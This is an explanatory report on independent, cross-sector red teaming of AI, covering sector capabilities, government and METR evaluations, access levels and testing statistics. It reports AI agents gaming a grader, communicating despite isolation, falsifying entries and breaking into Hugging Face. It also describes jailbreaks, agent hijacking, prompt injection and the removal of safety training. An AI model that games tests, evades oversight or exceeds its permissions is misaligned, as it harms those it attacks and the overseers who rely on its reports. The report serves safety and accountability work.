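# Independent, Cross-Sector Red Teams for AI: Whether They Can Be Set Up, and How

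## What a red team is, and who holds the models, the skills and the threat knowledge

A red team attacks a system, or deliberately searches it for failures, so that the owner learns of a weakness before an enemy does. In artificial intelligence (AI), the system is usually a large general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, and the failures range from abusive language to usable help with a weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, do much of this testing themselves. Whether AI could also have red teams that belong to no single company or government agency depends first on who has the models, the skilled people and the knowledge of real threats, and no one sector has all three.

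### From war games to AI

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces red teaming to warfare and religion hundreds of years ago, and reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the term for the players who stood in for the Soviet Union against an American "blue team". Computer security later borrowed the idea, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure it developed. A cyber red team agrees rules of engagement with the system's owner, works out which attackers the owner plausibly faces and imitates their methods. It then reports what it found through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the owner first and publishing after an agreed period for repair.

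The term "red teaming" is used more loosely for AI. Typically, the organisers tell testers what the model must not do, and the testers keep prompting it with different tactics until it does. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from academia, government and industry to discuss AI testing. They generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and that it had no established best practices yet (CSET, 2025). The 2023 US executive order on AI defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues complain that this definition leaves open who should test, with what resources, and what happens to the findings. They looked at six exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on Claude 2, and found little in common. Some organisers hand-picked experts,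 some recruited crowds, and some used language models to attack language models. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to provoke. The public could see examples of the harmful output in only three of the six cases.

Part of the trouble is that cyber red teams and AI red teams barely talk to each other. Sinha and colleagues draw on a literature review in which none of 69 papers on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of 99 papers on AI red teams reported routine security steps such as scanning or vulnerability analysis. They want the two fields to merge because an attacker will target the weakest point, whether it is in the model or in the ordinary software around it. Others argue that AI is fundamentally different and that security's categories would stifle a young field. Merging looks right for AI agents, which act through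 layers of conventional software. It helps less with repair, because security teams expect the owner to patch a flaw and, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied images doctored to fool classifiers for more than a decade and made little progress. An AI red team may also need people whom few security firms employ, such as psychologists to assess harms to users' mental health and chemists or virologists to assess whether a model helps with weapons.

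### Tests, audits and the people who carry them out

Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, which is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A set of a thousand exam questions is also an evaluation, but it isn't red teaming because nobody is trying to attack the system. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, and auditors read records and interview staff as well as testing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine information security, internal use of models and how a company makes safety decisions. If a developer's policy forbids its model to help with nerve agents, a red team tries to make the model help anyway, while an auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

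Red teams and audits also support different conclusions. A red team can prove that a flaw exists, but its failure to find one proves very little, since the next team may think of another attack. CSET warns that people still hear "we red-teamed it" as a guarantee. An audit is designed to provide assurance, and auditors can state how much it provides. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature that treating a red team as an audit makes people share less about possible vulnerabilities. That seems right, since staff who expect to be graded have a reason to withhold information.

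Who does the testing matters as much as the method. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, calls independent, third-party evaluation "a cornerstone of AI accountability". Strictly speaking, a developer's own staff do first-party testing, outsiders under contract do second-party testing, and outsiders independent of the developer do third-party testing. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more broadly, to include an auditor paid by the audited company, though they treat the payment as a danger to manage. In this sense, a third-party evaluator is any tester who neither builds the system nor belongs to the company that does. A university group that tests a chatbot through its public website qualifies, and so does a consultancy under contract to the developer, though the two may not be equally free to speak.

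### Where the models and the researchers are

Companies produce most notable AI models, although academia is often named alongside industry as a home for AI research and proprietary models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities alone produced one, and companies and universities together produced five. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research organisation Epoch AI selects the models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the list is not a complete count, and many of the models on it are not at the frontier. Developers offered access to 45 of the 95 through a programming interface (an API), which lets outsiders send inputs and read outputs while the model stays on the company's machines. They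 did not release the training code for 80.

Published AI research, by contrast, comes mostly from universities. Among 2024 papers whose authors' affiliations Stanford HAI could identify, universities produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and non-profits 4.6%. The number of industry papers among the hundred most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies may be publishing less of what they know, so this fall does not show that they have lost expertise.

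Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, give the closest look at safety work in particular. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. To avoid crediting a company with a whole paper on the strength of one co-author, they split each paper among institutions in proportion to authorship. The results for all generative AI research were these:

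| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |

In the sample studied by Strauss and colleagues, universities wrote more than twice as many papers as companies, which does not support their statement that corporations carry out the "vast preponderance" of AI research. Influence, however, was concentrated in a few companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations on safety and reliability than any university in the sample, even though the universities had 795 such papers to the companies' 383 before the adjustment for authorship. The companies' influence came mostly from work on testing and on aligning models with their developers' intentions, while research on bias was far more prominent at the universities.

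The sample stops in March 2025, covers eleven institutions, and seems to miss an OpenAI paper with some 13,000 citations, though including it would only widen the companies' lead. Citations are also a poor guide to how many people can break a model, and the evidence on that is thinner. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, wrote in 2024 that talent was concentrating inside private AI labs and that this weakened the capacity for independent evaluation. It took the point from Anthropic, which is an interested party but presumably knows its own hiring. But the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia, according to a third party's summary of *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026). An outside team would recruit from people with new doctorates, though they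 are not experienced red-teamers.

### What each sector could bring

Knowledge of threats is split between governments and companies, a division that discussions of industry and academia usually leave out. Governments hold classified information, such as intelligence on weapons programmes and hostile hacking groups. Companies hold information that may never be classified, including incident reports and logs of what people ask their models to do. Strauss and colleagues stress that outsiders have nothing equivalent. Brundage and colleagues add that developers already withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for fear of helping malicious readers. A university team may therefore have the skill to attack a model without knowing which of its answers would be useful to a real attacker.

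Only governments have legal authority. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Governments also have their own testing bodies. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test models that companies make available before release.

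It is harder to say who has the public's trust. *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that public trust continues to erode, but a general decline does not show whom people would believe about a dangerous model. The entries on trust below are therefore judgements rather than measurements.

| | Companies | Universities | Governments | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
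| Frontier models | Nearly all | Almost none | Access by agreement with companies | Almost none |
| Computing power | The largest share | Substantial at some elite universities | Some public research machines | Little |
| Specialist staff | Model builders and in-house testers | Most published researchers, and many biologists and chemists | Small testing bodies, weapons and intelligence specialists | Small evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research |
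| Classified threat information | Whatever governments share | Individuals with clearance | Nearly all | Individuals with clearance |
| Legal authority | Ownership, and so the power to refuse | None | Power to require tests and audits | None |
| Public trust | Weak where they judge their own products | Stronger where work is open, weaker where companies fund it | Varies with politics | Varies with the funder |

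Frontier AI developers come closest to having everything a red team needs. They can run technically excellent red teams, and several do. But sceptics have no reason to accept a developer's verdict, and developers see classified material only if a government chooses to show it to them. Governments have authority and classified material but no frontier models of their own to test. Universities and non-profits can supply people who work for neither developers nor governments, but they must ask others for almost everything else.

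### Closed general models, open scientific ones

Industry and academia also present different problems that need different remedies. Companies own the general-purpose models that attract most of the concern, and these models are largely closed. Universities have much of the talent, and they also have specialised scientific models, such as those that predict how proteins fold or propose new ones. RFdiffusion, a well-known protein-design model, came out of the University of Washington. Companies build specialised models too (AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's), but the development of these models is far more dispersed than that of frontier general-purpose models.

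These scientific models are seldom red-teamed. CSET suggests this is because discussion of AI safety centres on highly capable general-purpose models, while a specialised model has a narrow use and few users. A model with few users can still be dangerous. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), one analysis found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools that the analysts examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, report that 23% of leading tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. If the 57 tools are the base, that is about eight out of thirteen. The 61.5% figure appears in both publications, so they probably rely on the same analysis and should not count as two confirmations. Bengio and colleagues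 also report that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

A red team's first obstacle with a closed general model is permission, because the company decides who gets access and how much. Anyone can download an open biological tool and start testing it, but red teams lack money, biological expertise and someone who can act on the findings, since a developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Gaining access to every frontier model would not provide any of these.

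### Independent and cross-sector are separate properties

A team is independent if the tested party has no control over what the team tests, concludes or publishes. It is cross-sector if it draws staff, knowledge or authority from industry, academia, government and civil society, and tests the models of more than one developer. A team can be either without the other, though people who call for an "independent, cross-sector" team often speak as if being cross-sector made it independent.

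METR, a non-profit evaluator, is close to independent but not cross-sector. No developer owns it, but it is a single civil society organisation with no legal power to enter a company. In March 2026 it piloted what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls the first embedded assessment of frontier AI, in which outside testers work temporarily inside a developer. How independent such a team remains once inside depends on the terms it accepts.

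The public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 drew a very mixed group of participants, but the companies still decided what they could test. The White House encouraged the exercise, and thousands of people attacked models from several developers. The developers had volunteered those models, and participants could reach them only through APIs and in timed sessions.

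## Why a team outside any one company or agency is wanted

People usually justify outside red teams by saying that AI companies evaluate their own systems. There are other arguments, and they don't all call for the same kind of team. A single government agency could deal with a company's conflict of interest, provided the company had no control over the agency. Comparing developers requires a tester that several of them will give access to their systems. Only two of the usual arguments point towards a team drawn from several sectors: every agency answers to somebody, and testing for some harms requires expertise that no single body has.

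### Companies grade their own work

A frontier developer chooses the tests for its own model, judges the results, and makes money if it releases the model. Even if everyone is honest, people who have spent months on a model will tend to interpret ambiguous results favorably, and a company with a launch date has a reason to stop testing early. To find out how much this affects the company's conclusions, someone outside has to judge the same evidence independently, as METR has done several times with Anthropic.

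In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR has since updated that review. Anthropic issued another risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated how much Anthropic's AI development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research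 group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

These disagreements are modest. METR did not uncover a hidden danger, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But in both reviews the outsider was less reassured than the company, and a company that sets its own early-warning threshold shouldn't be the only one to decide whether it has crossed it. Anthropic invited METR in, and a developer that expected a bad review could choose not to ask for one, so we can learn little from these cases about the companies with the most to hide.

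The conflict of interest is stronger when a company is about to release a model. In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking skills. After six hours of expert red teaming, it found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, while allowing that the model might be perfectly safe. That seems fair, since OpenAI chose the other testers and reported their results. The case also shows that a tester's independent judgement can achieve little alone, since UK AISI found the flaw but had no power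 to delay the release until it had checked the fix.

### What government testers found at OpenAI in 2025

The case for an outside team would be weak if outsiders rarely found problems that insiders had missed. The best-documented evidence that they do find them comes from CAISI and UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's systems, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes in some detail.

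CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for a user. Its team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI combined these conventional software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker misleads an AI agent through the material it reads, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

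According to OpenAI's post, CAISI's testers at first judged the flaws useless to an attacker, and changed their minds only after considering the software flaws and the AI flaws together. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relies on that post but attributes the first judgement to OpenAI's engineers, probably because of a misreading. It therefore presents the episode as outsiders overruling complacent engineers. With that corrected, the episode is weaker evidence that insiders are blind to their own mistakes. It is better evidence for having people with different skills on one team and giving them time.

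UK AISI instead tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the agent's release in July and GPT-5's in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also stopped banning their accounts. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made changes to the product and to how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

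By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account before the attack was finished.

Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the company being tested. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the in-depth access, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the findings. There is no sign that OpenAI misreported anything, and it published some embarrassing facts, but readers cannot tell whether the testers raised a problem that OpenAI left out.

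### One team, several developers

Someone who tests only one company's model cannot know whether its flaws are unusual. Comparing several companies' models would help governments and customers choose between them, and might push the weakest developers to improve.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models with some of the outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic's testers found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, though OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI's testers found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The exercise showed that rivals can test each other's models without disaster, and each company learned something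 its own staff might not have looked for. It could not produce a fair ranking, because each company had developed its tests while studying its own models and had a commercial interest in the result.

A team that belonged to neither would avoid that problem, and METR came close to being one in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and to non-public information about how it used and monitored its agents. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

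METR organised the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It combined its own evaluations with published research and information from the companies. It concluded that the agents plausibly had what they needed to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against being found and stopped. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. No single company could have reached this conclusion about the industry, because none has inside access to the other three.

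METR did not, however, rank the companies. It acknowledges that it tried not to invite striking comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, because its work depends on good relations with all four. METR is the best example of one team working across several developers, yet it described the industry as a whole and withheld the comparison that would have been most useful to a regulator. A team would need firmer rights of access before it could risk publishing a ranking.

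METR's other work shows the same dependence. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR reports on models since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR produced the other three without any company's involvement, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

A related argument is that a flaw in one developer's model may exist in another's. This is likely because developers train similar models in similar ways and build similar products around them, and the 2025 tests offer some support. CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's systems as well as OpenAI's. According to CyberScoop, at Anthropic they found prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model, much as ChatGPT Agent was hijacked) and a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead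 of patching it. The same kinds of weakness turned up at both companies. It is less clear whether the testers used what they learned at one to find flaws faster at the other. OpenAI's account does not mention Anthropic, and a tester bound by confidentiality may not be free to pass on a warning. A shared team is useful here only if its agreements let it tell other developers what to look for.

### Investigating after something has gone wrong

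Outsiders can also investigate accidents. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to form their own view of what the agents had done and why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for a way to deceive the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators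 also estimated that agents had falsified entries, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back in early August after they questioned how it had constructed the datasets. They returned again in the middle of the month, when OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts because their second report had noted gaps. This is a good argument for outside investigators, because their persistence improved the evidence. Some of the findings may also help other developers. The creators of the hacking test estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and any company that gives its agents the same test should know what impossible tasks led these agents to do.

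OpenAI nevertheless set the scope, including the dates covered. It excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and the agents' later compromise of its infrastructure, and it could redact anything non-public. The public therefore has an outside account of how the agents behaved but no outside opinion on whether the repairs will work.

The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, more than they could read in the time available. They handed much of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR reports that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the attackers' behaviour look more innocent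 than it was.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on it. METR noticed no lies in the analysis, but could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators and was not confident that they would have caught it. The investigators took no fee, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. A team with access to several developers' models could have checked one model's analysis against another's. OpenAI might well have refused to let a rival's model process its confidential transcripts, so an outside team would probably need its own computers to run such checks.

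### Agencies have their own missions

CAISI and UK AISI can find serious flaws and have no products to sell. The usual reason given for wanting more than a government agency is that an agency tests what its government cares about. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, writes in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that President Trump tasked CAISI with working alongside leading American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks. CAISI is therefore under instruction to be a partner of the companies it tests. UK AISI's two stated purposes are to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems.

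CyberScoop also reports that both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and that critics wondered whether the two governments were giving up on technical safeguards to help their industries compete. So far, the institutes have continued their technical work. After the name changes, UK AISI worked for months on OpenAI's biological safeguards, and CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent.

Politics probably has more influence over which questions an agency asks and what it publishes. An agency responsible for national security will test whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, but has little reason to test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in one language than another. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the US government had never released a report on a red-teaming exercise that NIST had supported in October 2024. People familiar with the matter told WIRED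 that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration.

Defenders of public agencies can reply that it is good for agencies to answer to elected politicians, and that private evaluators also have missions and funders. METR, for example, concentrates on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, presumably with its donors' approval. This is a good reply to the claim that leaving government makes a team neutral. It is a weaker objection to a team with sponsors from several sectors, because no single sponsor could drop a subject or bury a report, though the team might agree to test only what none of its sponsors would object to.

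### Expertise that no single body has

Mixed expertise was decisive in both of the 2025 tests. CAISI's testers understood both cybersecurity and AI agents, and UK AISI combined biosecurity specialists with people who knew how to attack models. The tests are often cited in support of cross-sector teams, but each team worked inside a single agency. They show that a red team needs people from several disciplines and that a well-funded agency can hire them. The argument for involving several sectors is stronger when a team lacks knowledge that government laboratories do not recruit for, such as how people in a particular place speak and what they find insulting or dangerous.

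Public red-teaming exercises are meant to supply that knowledge. After the 2023 event at DEF CON, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and NIST ran a national pilot in 2024. In its online stage, 457 people enrolled to test three models, and strong performers could go on to an in-person event at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October. According to WIRED, a few dozen researchers spent two days there attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, for example by producing misinformation or leaking personal data. The participants also tried out NIST's list of AI risks and found some of its categories too loosely defined to use, which the companies' own testers would have been unlikely to tell NIST.

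In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge with Humane Intelligence for participants from nine Asian countries. Several dozen specialists in their own languages and cultures met in Singapore, and a few hundred people joined online. They tested four language models for cultural bias in English and regional languages, and got them to produce stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and place of origin, often with ordinary requests. A Californian company could hire people from nine countries to do this, but few developers had, and an American security agency would have no obvious reason to.

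The exercises also had limits. Participants used models that the developers had agreed to offer, largely as customers would, so they could not have done what UK AISI did with OpenAI's unreleased safeguards and monitors. No organiser could responsibly invite the public to try to get a model's help with biological weapons. Some of the 457 people who enrolled may not have tested anything. The count of 139 problems shows that a small crowd can find many quickly, but it does not measure how often ordinary users run into them. Large public events are useful for learning what to test, and smaller teams with better access can then find out how serious the problems are.

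### The case against outsiders

Outsiders need help from the people who built a system, but this does not mean that those people should also decide whether it passes. The builders usually know the system best, including which parts they rushed and what they tried that failed, and a newcomer may spend a week learning what an engineer could explain in an hour. UK AISI's success relied on OpenAI's internal documents, custom test configurations and technical staff. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's staff collected the data and answered questions, while the outsiders asked for what was missing and drew their own conclusions.

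Speed is a more serious worry. A company dealing with an attack in progress can't stop to brief outsiders. The Decoder reports that METR itself says a full outside investigation of a serious incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The findings of even the brief investigation at OpenAI came out more than six weeks after the attack began. Releases are urgent too. In the GPT-5.5 case, the last fix arrived too late for the outsiders to check it before launch.

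However, nothing in the record suggests that outsiders have to delay repairs. CAISI reported its findings immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problems in a day. Most of the delay comes from treating each test as a separate event, with new contracts and new people who must learn the system. OpenAI found that continuing collaborations could achieve more than one-off pre-release tests, and METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess companies periodically rather than at each launch. A standing team would already know the system when something went wrong. It would still take some of the company's staff time, and in an emergency the company should probably be free to contain the damage before answering the team's questions.

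Neither an outside team nor an inside one can prove that no flaw remains, however fast it works or however much access it has. But testers can record how much effort an attack took. Reporting that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours is more informative than reporting only that one was found. UK AISI's observation that an attacker would trip many alarms by the end of its work with OpenAI is also useful. However, the effort depends on who is attacking and with what help. UK AISI had tools that no criminal would have, and OpenAI had switched off its account bans. Hours of work would be a much more meaningful measure if the same people attacked every developer's model with the same access, which is perhaps the best practical reason to have one team for several companies.

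Finally, outside testing can reassure people without giving them much reason to be reassured. A company can invite respected researchers, control what they see and publish, and then tell the public that independent experts have examined its model. Several of the exercises described here are open to this suspicion. Any company in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn before it approved the use of its non-public information, and readers would never have known that it had taken part. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed another part of the August report, but it did not do so and removed nothing. In METR's *Independent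 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

In METR's defence, readers know all this because METR published the terms of each engagement alongside its findings. For the Frontier Risk Report, it also obtained agreements under which the companies could not block publication. Sceptics can therefore judge how much to discount the results, which they can't do with a press release that mentions only "external red teaming". Disclosure is not enough, though, because nobody can discount for a review that a company quietly abandoned. An outside team could easily solve that problem by naming the participating companies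 before it starts work, so that any company that withdrew would have to do so publicly.

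## How outsiders can test a model they do not own

A company can let outsiders test a model without giving them a copy, and it can choose how much they see. Black-box access lets testers send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them see the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) and its internal workings. Grey-box access covers anything in between. In practice there are more than three levels of access, and at each one testers can learn something new and the company takes on a new risk.

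### The public product and the programming interface

Testers with the least access use the same public product as customers, which requires no special permission. They have found many weaknesses this way. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes some that appear when people write in languages with little text online. But a product has several layers, so when it refuses a request, testers can't tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the question or the website cut off the answer. Usage limits may also prevent them from running enough tests for a reliable result. Because this testing happens after release, the company risks little beyond embarrassment, but the public already has access to any danger the testers find.

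Access to an API before release solves the timing problem. Testers can automate thousands of queries, and some companies also show them the model's chain of thought, which helps them tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing to. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators of frontier models often get no more access than this. The company has to spend staff time on the testers, and details of an unreleased product could leak. If the API also returns the probability of each possible next word, a skilled tester can work out parts of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers.

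Some researchers think black-box access is a good starting point for an audit and often sufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of evidence in AI auditing, treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper points out that queries provide evidence about the actual system, work on any model design, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Running the same test on every model would be particularly useful to a team comparing several developers. However, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that, without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a failure is absent.

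### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Testers can prove less with queries than people tend to expect, even under the generous assumption that they can pick *n* requests at random from those that users really make. Suppose the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

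After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one failure per thousand uses. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the tests are consistent with as many as 100,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't establish that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need about 300 million clean results, equal to three days of the model's traffic. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable when the failures are clumsy translations, but it would be alarming if they were usable help with a weapon.

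A red team can't use this formula. It assumes that the tests are independent and represent ordinary use, but red-teamers choose prompts that look likely to work and change each one after seeing the last answer. If a model withstands 3,000 attacks, it may fail far less than once in a thousand ordinary uses, since ordinary users aren't trying to break it. But it might fail every time against an attacker with a trick the team never considered, and that attacker needs only one successful prompt, which can then be reused.

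Slightly deeper access makes each query more informative. Suppose a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular forbidden word. Testers who see only the answers would have to ask it about 30,000 times to be 95% sure of seeing the word at least once. Testers who can also read the model's probabilities could learn the chance by asking once, though they would still have to think of the question.

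### Versions without safeguards and training checkpoints

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and usually add filters around them. Many can also provide a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse, and can switch the filters off. Testers can then see how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed, and measure how much the safeguards achieve by running the same tests with and without them. UK AISI had this kind of access when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025.

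Tests on a helpful-only model don't reveal how the released product will behave, and testers still see only outputs. This access is riskier for the company than an ordinary API because it exposes the model in its most dangerous form. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses the model to prepare a cyberattack. Leaked notes from an honest evaluator could also help criminals.

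Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saved at different points in training. A team that runs the same tests on several checkpoints can see roughly when a dangerous skill appeared and whether later training made an unwanted behaviour less common. The team can't be sure that the behaviour has gone, because it may only have become harder to trigger. A series of checkpoints could also show a competitor how the training progressed.

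Companies keep changing models until launch, so testers may examine a different version from the one customers receive. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a company could deliberately submit a version that tests well and sell one that customers prefer. They suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would cost little, but outsiders would still need a way to check that the released product's identifier was genuine.

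### Weights and internal workings

Testers with access to a model's weights can calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if they altered the input slightly. They can then use the gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. Researchers could not see inside those models, so they developed attacks on openly available models and found that the same attacks worked on the closed ones. Denying testers the weights therefore does not stop a determined attacker from using this method.

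Testers can also retrain the model. As Casper and colleagues note, researchers have undone most of a language model's safety training by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples. This can reveal dangerous knowledge that the model still has but normally refuses to share. Interpretability tools, which examine what a model represents internally, can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. An auditor limited to queries can only compare conversations, but one with access to the internals can check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it can hardly be tailoring its answers to them.

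The case for white-box testing is stronger in principle than in practice. It is best established for image models, where testers can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models still rely on people writing prompts. Interpretability tools are also imperfect, and no one yet knows how to analyze a large model thoroughly.

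Giving outsiders access to the weights puts the company's main asset at risk. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and without the developer's filters or account bans.

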